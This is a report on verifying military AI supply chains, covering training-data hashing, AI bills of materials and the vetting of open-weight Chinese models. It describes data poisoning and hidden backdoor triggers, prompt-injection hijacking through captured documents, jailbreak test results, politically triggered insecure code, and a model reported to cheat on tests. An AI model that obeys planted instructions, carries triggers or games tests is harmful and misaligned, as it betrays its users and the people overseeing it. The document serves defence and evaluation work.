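Even a complete family tree does not show what data the first model in it was trained on. A developer can begin to document that data by hashing the training files and signing the list of hashes. *Sentry* (2025) applies signatures to datasets as well as models, and *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering the dataset's hashes in a public log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the record later. Hashing ten terabytes of data at one gigabyte a second takes less than three hours.

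The log proves that the dataset existed by a certain date, but not that the developer trained only on that dataset. A dishonest developer could log a clean dataset and then add 250 poisoned documents during training.

Trusted hardware could close part of this gap. A protected processor can sign a statement identifying the program it ran and the inputs it used. For training, that statement would link the dataset's hash to the finished weights. The buyer would have to trust the chip's maker, and a large training run would need such statements from thousands of chips. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) concluded that existing approaches had no efficient way to cryptographically bind training data records to the resulting models. Even a small fine-tuning change forced developers to measure the whole model again.

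An inspector can also repeat parts of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and the inspector reruns a few randomly chosen stretches from the logged data to check whether each produces the next saved version. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats ten, using about 1 percent of the original computation. If the developer had slipped one poisoned document into each of 250 stretches, the inspector would have about a 94 percent chance of choosing at least one of them. If all 250 documents were in a single stretch, the chance would fall to 1 percent. Even rerunning a poisoned stretch may not reveal the tampering, because different machines can round numbers differently, and the inspector has to allow for small discrepancies that might hide a small change.

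Cryptographers have also developed proofs that let a buyer verify a training run without seeing the data or repeating the work. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training, so the method is impractical for a large commercial model.

The army can check its own fine-tuning more easily. The contractor can hand over the 20,000 frames, the training code, the starting weights and the random seed, which fixes the order of the frames and other random choices. A government laboratory could then quickly repeat the whole fine-tuning run on similar hardware. If the two detectors match, the contractor added nothing to the listed data and did not edit the weights afterwards. A match would not reveal poison in the listed frames or in the model the contractor downloaded, because both detectors would contain it.

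## AI bills of materials for models and datasets

Repeating a fine-tuning run requires an exact list of what went into it. A bill of materials records this list in a standard format that software can search.

Software companies already use software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components, normally with each one's supplier, version and hash. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging library used by thousands of products, and many organisations spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. With an SBOM for every product, they could have searched for Log4j and had a list the same day.

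An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds a record of a model's origins to the software packages listed in an SBOM. It names the base model, the training and evaluation data, the source of the labels and the training settings, and gives a supplier, licence and hash for each model and dataset. An SBOM for the army's vehicle detector would list the image-processing library, the program that loads the model, and perhaps a hundred other packages. It might include the weights as a single file with a hash, but it would not connect that file to the downloaded model, the 20,000 frames or the subcontractor that labelled them.

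Some of these entries matter for security even though they look like minor engineering details. An investigator who finds poisoned data in a dataset needs to know how many training passes the developer made over it, because that number can determine whether a backdoor works, as it did in the distillation experiments. The evaluation data belongs on the list because a model trained on its own test frames will get an inflated score.

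### SPDX and CycloneDX

Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security non-profit. CycloneDX has supported machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX 3.0 added separate profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A link that marks one model as the descendant of another | A pedigree entry that lists the model's ancestors |
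| Training and evaluation data | Separate "trained on" and "tested on" links | One list of datasets for both purposes |
| Training settings | A field for settings, plus free text about the training | The learning method and network design, with room elsewhere for the build steps |
| Data collection | Fields for the collection process, sensor, noise and known bias | A description, plus the data's owner, steward and custodian |
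| Sensitivity | Four colours from a civilian information-sharing scheme | Free text |
| Accuracy | Named measures and decision thresholds | Named measures, which can cover one slice of the data |
| Source of labels | No field of its own | No field of its own |
| Missing information | Each link can be complete, incomplete or "no assertion" | Each group of components can be complete, incomplete or unknown |

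SPDX suits drone footage better than CycloneDX because it has a place to record the sensor and distinguishes training data from test data. CycloneDX makes it easier to identify who is responsible for a dataset. It can also record accuracy for separate slices of data, which is useful because average accuracy can hide damage to one class, as it did in BadNets.

The choice of format matters less than what the supplier writes in it. Nearly all the AI fields are optional and many accept free text, so a bill that describes the training data as "various sources" can still be valid. Neither format has a dedicated field for the company that labelled the data, so a buyer who wants that information has to ask for it in the contract and specify where to record it.

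### A bill for the vehicle detector

The table shows a shortened bill of materials for the detector, with invented values. The last two columns, which would not appear in a real one, show how much of the bill the army could confirm for itself.

| Entry | What the contractor writes | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered model | Version 2.1, with its SHA-256 hash | Verifiable | The army can hash the file it received |
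| Base model | The laboratory's vision model, version 3 | Verifiable | Signatures and tests of the weights can confirm it |
| Software libraries | 104 packages with version numbers | Verifiable | A scanner can list what is in the package |
| Fine-tuning data | 20,000 frames, 2,000 of them from the ally, with hashes | Verifiable if the contractor hands over the frames and code | The army can repeat the run and compare the weights |
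| Training settings | 30 passes, random seed 17 | Verifiable on the same condition | Wrong settings would produce different weights |
| Evaluation data | 3,000 frames that the model did not train on | Verifiable if the army receives both sets | Software can search for shared frames |
| Source of labels | The subcontractor and 12 named staff | Supplier's word | A name in a log does not prove who drew the box |
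| Licence of the base model | Free for any use | Partly supplier's word | The army can read the licence but not confirm that the laboratory had rights to every picture |
| Pretraining data | Public web images, no list available | Supplier's word | Only the laboratory knows, and it may refuse to tell |
| Who controlled each website when the laboratory copied it | Unknown | Nobody can supply it | The laboratory never recorded it, and domains have changed hands since |

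The army can confirm the entries about its own fine-tuning fairly easily, but those about pretraining come from a laboratory that may have no contract with the army or its contractor.

### The US Army's proposal and the vendors' objections

The US Army tried to make contractors supply much of this information. Young Bang, then principal deputy to the Army's acquisition chief, raised the idea in May 2023 and promoted it at a conference in Georgia that August. He called AI bills of materials "critical for us" and invited companies to object if the Army asked for too much. Colin Demarest of the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET reported that Bang also assured companies that the Army did not want their intellectual property and would not reverse-engineer their products to put them out of business.

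The Army put the proposal in writing on 30 October 2023, in a request for information from Project Linchpin, its programme for developing and delivering AI for intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Army issues new RFIs for Project Linchpin artificial intelligence initiative*, the bill would have three parts:

- an SBOM of the components used to build and validate the model
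- the model's properties, design, training data, settings and intended use
- the "lineage and pedigree" of the data

The U.S. Army's *Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill of Materials for AI/ML Ops* (2023) gave companies until 1 December to reply in no more than seven pages. The Army wanted to know what an AI bill of materials would cost and which tools could produce one. Breaking Defense's *Army moving out on AI BOM concept for Project Linchpin* reported that the Army also asked whether something else would protect the supply chain better.

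*Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, a summary published by the security company Trail of Bits, supported the idea but argued that a static list misses parts of training that an attacker could exploit, such as the order in which the model sees its data. The company wanted the bill to cover specialised processors, data labels and the labelling procedure. It also called for a robust database of weaknesses specific to AI models and their data pipelines, because auditors would need one to check a bill for known weaknesses. It found that the databases proposed so far did not clearly define an AI vulnerability, and said that tools to trace the origin of data automatically were "still years away".

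Other companies objected to disclosure itself. On 22 April 2024 Bang told reporters that the Army would instead ask for an "AI summary card", comparing it to a baseball card with a few statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* attributed the retreat to an industry outcry over intellectual property. The Army planned to rely more on its own checks, testing and retraining outside models in an environment it controlled.

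The companies' objection to disclosing some of the entries was reasonable. A competitor who learned a model's training settings and exact mix of data could save months of experiments, and a government office that collects such details from many companies may leak them. The objection is much weaker for hashes and the names of open-weight base models. A hash reveals nothing useful about how a model works, and a base model's name is sensitive only if the supplier wants to hide that it used the model.

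The public descriptions of the card mention neither. At the same briefing, Linchpin project lead Bharat Patel listed what the Army wanted to know about open-source models, including how the original was trained and "who touched that model". Statistics about an algorithm's performance and purpose would not answer these questions. *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024) quotes both officials.

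The Army could have protected the sensitive entries without giving up the rest. A supplier could deliver the names and hashes but keep the settings and data mix in its own records. It could then give the Army a hash of those records, as a custodian of secret drone footage might. The Army still could not search the withheld entries before an incident.

### What the Army requires in 2026

The Army went ahead with software bills of materials (SBOMs) for ordinary software when its acquisition chief, Douglas Bush, signed the *Software Bill of Materials Policy* on 16 August 2024. The policy requires programme offices to put SBOM requirements into new contracts, extend them to subcontractors at every level, store the SBOMs securely and monitor them for new vulnerabilities. Commercial off-the-shelf products need an SBOM only where the supplier already offers one. Officials had 90 days to write guidance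 and programme offices had another 90 to apply it, so the deadline was February 2025.

The policy does not mention AI. It clearly covers the vehicle detector's libraries, but may not cover the training frames or the weights. US procurement rules generally exclude databases from their definition of computer software, so a contractor could argue that the 20,000 frames fall outside that definition. A contractor could argue that a weights file falls inside or outside it. The policy also exempts cloud services "at this time", so it does not cover any model that soldiers use through a supplier's online service.

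The August 2024 policy remains in force until the Army replaces it, rescinds it or writes it into a regulation, and it appears to be the Army's closest thing to a general AIBOM requirement in 2026. Federal News Network reported that Bang had also promised a separate policy on bills of materials for data during fiscal year 2025, but there is no public sign that the Army issued one. Even ordinary SBOM requirements were not yet common in federal solicitations by October 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

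Since Bush signed the policy, the U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-26 (Supply Chain Risk Management for Weapon Systems)* (2025) has replaced an earlier directive that the policy cites. The new directive requires contracts to include language on supply-chain risk. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a faster route for vendors to get software accredited, in October 2026. The Army plans to use advanced AI models in the security testing. An accreditation service that every vendor passes through would be a sensible place to collect AI bills, since the Army could refuse any model submitted without one.

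### The G7's seven clusters

Civilian cybersecurity agencies have published a more detailed list. On 12 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, working with the European Commission, released minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The document groups 50 elements into seven clusters (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

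| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself, including its author, date, version and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The parts of the whole system, its producer and how data moves through it |
| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, version, hash, training methods, licence and description |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, contents, hash, sensitivity and licence |
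| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a bill for the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

These supplement the elements of an ordinary SBOM, which CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners updated in July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises starting with the ordinary elements for any software and adding others for AI.

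Several of the G7's choices would help a military buyer. The metadata cluster lists the bill's author separately from the product's maker, so the army could see that its contractor, not the laboratory, wrote the entry for the downloaded model. An author without access to a model file must enter its hash as unknown. The sensitivity entry allows for data related to national security. But the two entries most relevant to tampering are not prominent. The base model appears under the general description of a model, and the labelling steps appear as an example of what to include under a dataset's provenance, so a supplier could fill in all 50 elements and disclose very little about either.

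The working group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromised model could do. It left the element out because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules. SPDX already has a field for autonomy, so an army could still require it.

The G7 list is voluntary, and the working group warns that a bill will not secure a supply chain unless buyers connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The US law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that a bill could also help companies meet parts of the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts systems built solely for military use, but an army that buys a commercial model may benefit from documents the maker prepared for civilian customers.

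### Why suppliers and buyers are waiting for each other

AI bills of materials remain uncommon even though formats for them exist. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), published in June by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, argues that this is because suppliers and customers have never agreed on the minimum contents. Suppliers don't want to pay to collect information that no customer may request. Customers can't easily require a bill in a contract if nobody has settled what counts as one, and companies that make software for producing bills don't know what to build.

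They argue that the G7 list does not solve this. It is optional, so it sets no minimum requirement, and entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They also fault the G7 for not developing the list through an open process with industry, the approach they credit for the success of SBOMs. Friedman led some of the earlier SBOM work for the US government and may favour its methods, but the complaint about open-ended entries is easy to confirm, since one supplier could answer "access controls" where another attached 40 pages.

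Friedman and Leiserson suggest a shorter starting list of 21 fields for models and datasets. Under their proposal, government contracts would first require suppliers to keep an inventory of their models, data and software and to answer questions about new risks, without prescribing a format. Meanwhile, a working group of companies, officials and researchers would agree on the contents of a standard AI bill of materials. Their model legislation allows 540 days for that agreement and another 180 to change the procurement rules, so contracts might not require the bills until almost two years after the law passes.

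The first stage would avoid some of the opposition that defeated the Army's proposal, because the details would stay with the supplier. But the customer would have to rely on the supplier's assurance that the inventory exists and is good enough. This stage also could not produce information that the supplier never had. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so the data's origin will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want those gaps recorded as "known unknowns". An army could then at least count how many of its systems rely on undisclosed data, which it cannot do if suppliers omit the field.

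A proposal written specifically for the Pentagon goes further. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy lieutenant for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, recommends one bill with seven parts:

- a card describing the model
- a card describing its training and test data, including how people labelled it
- the full training history
- a list of pretrained components with their licences and origins
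- a list of software dependencies
- the results of adversarial security tests
- the government's rights to use each part

An AI bill of materials would accompany a model from one military service to another. Courtney points out that a January 2026 order from the defense secretary calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, while security approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in each service. With a common bill of materials, a second service could review a model for intelligence analysis or logistics in 15 days by building on the first service's evidence. Models for weapons and targeting would still go through a full assessment.

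The test results and usage rights are the most useful additions. Test results give the buyer evidence as well as a description. Before the Army built a product on a base model, a rights entry would show whether the model's licence forbids commercial or government use. The full training history is the hardest part to obtain because it includes the settings and intermediate weights, which go beyond what vendors refused to give the Army in 2024. Courtney offers no way to make a commercial laboratory hand them over. Courtney can cite some support from Congress, since the explanatory statement for the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 indicates that SBOM policies should also apply to the Pentagon's AI "where feasible", though vendors could easily dispute what is feasible.

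### Recalls, exclusions and liability

A fair criticism of AI bills of materials is that suppliers fill them in about themselves. A supplier can lie, or unknowingly list poisoned data as sound. Every entry in the vehicle detector's bill could be true, and the model would still fail to detect the painted tank.

An AI bill of materials becomes useful once somebody discovers a problem by other means. Suppose a laboratory announces that an employee tampered with version 3 of its vision model. An army with searchable bills for all its AI products can find the products whose bills list version 3, suspend them and start retraining. Without bills, it has to write to every contractor, and each contractor has to ask its own suppliers.

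The search depends on every record in the chain being correct. If each company correctly records its base model 90 percent of the time, the army has about a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of tracing a product back through three generations of models. At 60 percent accuracy, the chance falls to 22 percent. If a company doesn't know its base model, an entry of "unknown" is more useful in a recall than a guess, because the army then knows to check that product too.

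If the government bars a developer's models, an army can search its bills of materials for that developer's name and for models derived from the developer's work. A supplier determined to hide the connection would leave it out, but it would then have made a specific false statement that tests of the weights might expose, and it could not claim that nobody had asked.

That false statement also creates liability. Friedman and Leiserson note that delivering a product that differs from its bill could be a breach of contract on its face. Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and recklessly ignoring the truth counts as knowing. The falsehood has to matter to the decision to pay, so the contract should make an accurate bill a condition of acceptance. Liability doesn't deter a supplier who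 honestly doesn't know about the backdoor. It could also encourage cautious lawyers to write "unknown" in every difficult field, so a buyer should specify which entries a supplier may not leave unknown. For the vehicle detector, these would include at least the base model, the fine-tuning frames and the labelling company.

A collection of accurate bills of materials would also be valuable to an enemy, because it would show which base model or library is used in the most weapons. An army therefore needs to protect the collection more carefully than any single bill.

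Bills also go out of date. If the contractor retrains the detector without an ally's footage, the old bill describes a model that the army no longer uses. When the model is a file on a drone, software can detect the mismatch by comparing the file's hash with the one in the bill. The army can't run this check on a model behind a supplier's online service because it has no file to hash, so it could miss a change if the supplier replaces the weights without updating the bill.

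## Vetting open-weight models of foreign and commercial origin

An open-weight model gives armed forces a file to hash, but they want open weights mainly for other reasons. Suppose the army in the drone example also wants an assistant to translate captured documents, summarise reports and write short programs at a headquarters with no internet connection. The army can run an open-weight model on its own computers, fine-tune it on military vocabulary, and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. It pays for hardware and electricity but no fee per query.

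Open weights also let an army fine-tune a model to refuse fewer requests without the developer's agreement. Developers train commercial chatbots to decline many requests about weapons and violence, which can hinder soldiers' work. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

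Size limits where these models can be deployed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, or most of the memory of five NVIDIA H200 processors, and running the model requires additional memory. A headquarters or a ship could house a server of that size. A model with 20 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, needs about 10 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop.

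### Which models armed forces can choose from in 2026

The best-known US military deployments use closed models, whose developers keep the weights. The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Closed models can also run on classified networks if the supplier cooperates, which makes the supplier hard to do without. Changing suppliers is a large job. In September, for example, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

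American open-weight models are available too. Meta began allowing US defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models in November 2024, and Scale AI built a military version called Defense Llama. OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the startup EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned the smaller one for military tasks on devices without a network connection. Researchers in China with army ties had also adapted a foreign model, an early version of Llama, for military use by 2024.

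The strongest open-weight models now come from China, including GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen family. Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and puts it about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee concluded that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance that customers want.

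US law bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models and other covered AI, but a contractor could still deliver a Chinese model without knowing it. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) names three American companies whose products or operations rely on Chinese models, including Cursor, a tool programmers use to write code. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone by March 2026. Each of these derived models can carry a new name. Allied forces whose governments have no such ban may have to decide openly whether to use Chinese models.

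### What changes when the model runs offline

A foreign developer's online service and a downloaded copy of the same model carry different risks.

| Risk | Developer's online service | Same weights on isolated army computers |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state obtains prompts and documents | High, if the servers or the company are within its reach | Gone, unless other software sends the data out |
| The developer alters or withdraws the model | Possible at any time | Gone, but the army also gets no fixes |
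| The developer singles out one customer | Possible, because it knows who is asking | Possible only if the input reveals the user |
| Hidden trigger | Remains | Remains, but someone has to get the trigger into the input |
| Slanted answers | Remain, and the service may add its own filters | Remain, if they come from training |
| Insecure code | Remains | Remains, and spreads to wherever the army runs the code |
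| Hijacking | Remains | Remains, if the model reads material from outside |

Using DeepSeek's own service poses a data risk. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* says that the company stores users' prompts, the model's responses and device data on servers in China, where intelligence laws let the state demand data from companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* found that Americans' data passed through infrastructure linked to a company that the U.S. government has designated a Chinese military company. Running the weights offline ends this flow, as does using them through an American cloud provider, although that provider then handles the data.

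Isolation protects less against hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions hidden in something it reads instead of its user's. The headquarters assistant has no internet connection, but it reads captured documents, and an enemy could write documents expecting them to be captured. For example, the enemy could abandon a notebook containing an instruction to leave a unit out of the assistant's summary. The instruction could also include the trigger for a backdoor. Isolation also does not contain programs the assistant writes once somebody installs them on other computers.

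### Government tests of Chinese models

The most detailed official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST centre since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the results apply to offline use.

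Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by testers, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which words a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

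The hijacking and jailbreaking figures are evidence of poor quality rather than sabotage, because any attacker can exploit these weaknesses and a saboteur would want a way in that nobody else could use. The slanted answers are probably deliberate, since Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", but censorship is different from a hidden military trigger, which none of these benchmarks tested for. The comparison also had a political purpose. CAISI carried it out under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". Three of the four American models were closed, so the test partly compared closed models with open ones.

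Nine months later, another Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers set four malicious tasks and chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of task and hiding place. None of the chosen attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Buyers therefore can't infer from the DeepSeek results that all Chinese models are easy to hijack.

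GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step. This may not matter to a military buyer, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals.

The language of the test can change the result. In late 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with an average of about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An army that tested the model only in English and then used it on Chinese documents would have measured about a quarter of the slant.

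Developers' own scores can also mislead. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that favored its model, or its training data may have included questions from public tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results. An army should also choose its tests in advance and use questions it has never published.

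CAISI's cost comparisons have become more favourable to Chinese models. In 2025, one American model was on average 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. These are prices for online use, so they are a poor guide to the cost of running a model on army hardware.

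Tests of hacking ability don't check for hidden behaviour either, but they indicate how much damage a compromised agent could cause. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 in a simulated company network where a full attack took 32 steps. The model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Although the network had no defenders, a model with this much skill should not have free access to a headquarters network, whoever made it.

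### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, came closer to testing for a trigger. Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 and other models 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant context to the models' standing instructions, such as a statement that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this context, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code, and it was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

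With no added context, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerabilities, close to the 16 percent that Lawfare gives for a Western open model in the same test. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent (68 of 250 answers), about 20 more answers than its usual rate would produce. Among 121 versions, a few would differ by that much through chance alone. The stronger evidence is that the effect kept appearing with the same few subjects: Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans.

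R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases it planned the program in detail and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike used the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from training.

The refusals look like deliberate content control, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that R1 had learned negative associations with certain groups and that these affected the code it wrote, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The size of the effect supports this explanation. Planted backdoors in published experiments often work more than 90 percent of the time, while the Tibet prompt raised the rate of vulnerable code by 8 percentage points. However, a saboteur might prefer a small effect that is easy to deny, and the vulnerable code would put users at the same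 risk even if it were accidental.

CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model made by training Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek's R1. A test of that model's weights would correctly trace it to an American company, but its behaviour would still come partly from DeepSeek.

Booz Allen (2026), a large US defence contractor, ran a similar test focused on military users. It compared four Chinese coding models with Claude Opus 4.6, using prompts about the Navy, Taiwan's air defences and the defence industry, and varied the user's apparent employer. Three of the Chinese models repeatedly produced vulnerable code, especially for users who seemed to work for the US government. The flaws passed ordinary code review and were found only in security testing.

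The result is worrying but hard to interpret. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code*, the full study had 3,389 runs, but because of refusals the testers scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. If a model refused harder tasks from one kind of user but attempted them for another, comparing the remaining answers would be unfair. The scored runs also average only about 40 for each pairing of the five models and five kinds of user. The only American model tested was closed and expensive, so nobody can tell whether the Chinese models did worse because of their origin or because they were cheaper. Booz Allen describes its findings as averages over many uses, which is as consistent with a bias in training as with a planted trigger.

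### A vetting procedure

Security agencies from five countries contributed to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which gives general advice on AI systems that someone else developed. An army could turn that kind of advice into six steps for a downloaded language model. The steps apply equally to American models.

1. Check the source and the licence. The army verifies the publisher's signature and has the supplier name every earlier model that this one came from. It also reads the licence, which may restrict military use. Some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was considering export limits on open-weight models, so the army should not count on updates. Good paperwork still says little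 about training data. On NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* page, the entries for how Moonshot collected and labelled its data both read "Undisclosed". OpenAI did not publish the data for gpt-oss either.

2. Load the model in isolation. Engineers open the files on a computer with no network connection, in a format that can't run code, and watch for programs that try to write files or connect to something. They then confirm that the model reproduces some of the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 to rule out errors in its setup. They should use the compressed version that soldiers will use. This step catches malware and damaged files but not a backdoor in the weights.

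3. Compare it with related models. Tests of descent can expose a parent that the supplier didn't declare. Testers can also put the same questions to the model and its parent. If the two agree on almost everything except questions about one country or company, whoever fine-tuned the model probably caused the difference. A flaw in the parent will go unnoticed, since both models will share it.

4. Test behaviour in the intended task and language. For the headquarters assistant, this means real captured documents in the enemy's language, some with planted instructions, and a security scan of every program it writes. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, on biases in foreign policy advice, recommends that national security organisations test models continuously on realistic scenarios. Such tests will miss any trigger that the testers don't think to include.

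5. Scan for backdoors. Specialist tools search the weights for signs of a trigger, or watch the network's internal activity for something unusual. They work best on the kinds of backdoor that their designers had in mind, so a new kind may get through.

6. Restrict and monitor the model in use. The assistant can read documents and draft text, but it can't send messages or run its own programs. Software has to enforce these limits, because a written instruction may not hold: Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular caught that model violating instructions during tests. Restrictions limit the damage from a sudden, obvious failure. They do much less about a summary that quietly plays down one unit's movements, because writing summaries is exactly what the assistant is allowed to do.

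The behavioural tests need far more prompts than a demonstration would use. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19 to 27 percent, a tester needs about 400 answers with the suspect phrase and another 400 without it. Twenty of each would probably reveal nothing. Rare failures are harder still. If a model makes no serious error in n tests, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate on similar inputs is below roughly

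3 / n

After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.1 percent. It covers only inputs like those tested, so it does not apply to a document containing a trigger. CrowdStrike had an advantage because anyone could guess which subjects were sensitive in Beijing. A deliberately planted trigger would be much harder to guess.

If another language model does the monitoring, it should come from a different family than the model it monitors, or one trigger might affect both. The army should also keep a second vetted model ready. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that replacing a model and its descendants can take months, and compares the problem to the $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American phone networks. Each update changes the model's weights, so the army has to repeat the technical steps.

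### How much the developer's country should count

A model's origin is arguably a poor guide to its safety. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's test, and without the political context, R1's code was only slightly worse than a Western model's. American developers also train on web pages that strangers can edit, so an attacker could poison their data as easily as a Chinese company's. Lawfare discussed the CrowdStrike findings alongside evidence of bias in Grok, an American model.

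Origin is also becoming harder to define. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. If the agencies are right, some of these Chinese models' behavior is copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

The opposing argument is that acceptance tests can't rule out a trigger added at the Chinese government's direction. The state has legal powers over Chinese developers, and CrowdStrike notes that providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A government with that much access could order a company to add a trigger, which the company might be unable to refuse, or have one of its engineers add it secretly. There is no public evidence that Beijing has done either.

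A little arithmetic shows why both arguments can be right. Let p be the chance that a model has a planted backdoor before any testing, and d the share of backdoors that the tests would catch. If clean models always pass, the chance that a model which passed still has a backdoor is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose tests catch half of all backdoors, and the chance of a backdoor before testing is 2 percent for a model whose developer a rival state can command and 0.02 percent for one from a friendly country. If both models pass, the chances fall to about 1 percent and 0.01 percent, so the first model is still about 100 times riskier. These values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People who dismiss origin are in effect saying that the chance of a backdoor is similar for both models, and measurements of code quality or hijacking can't settle that.

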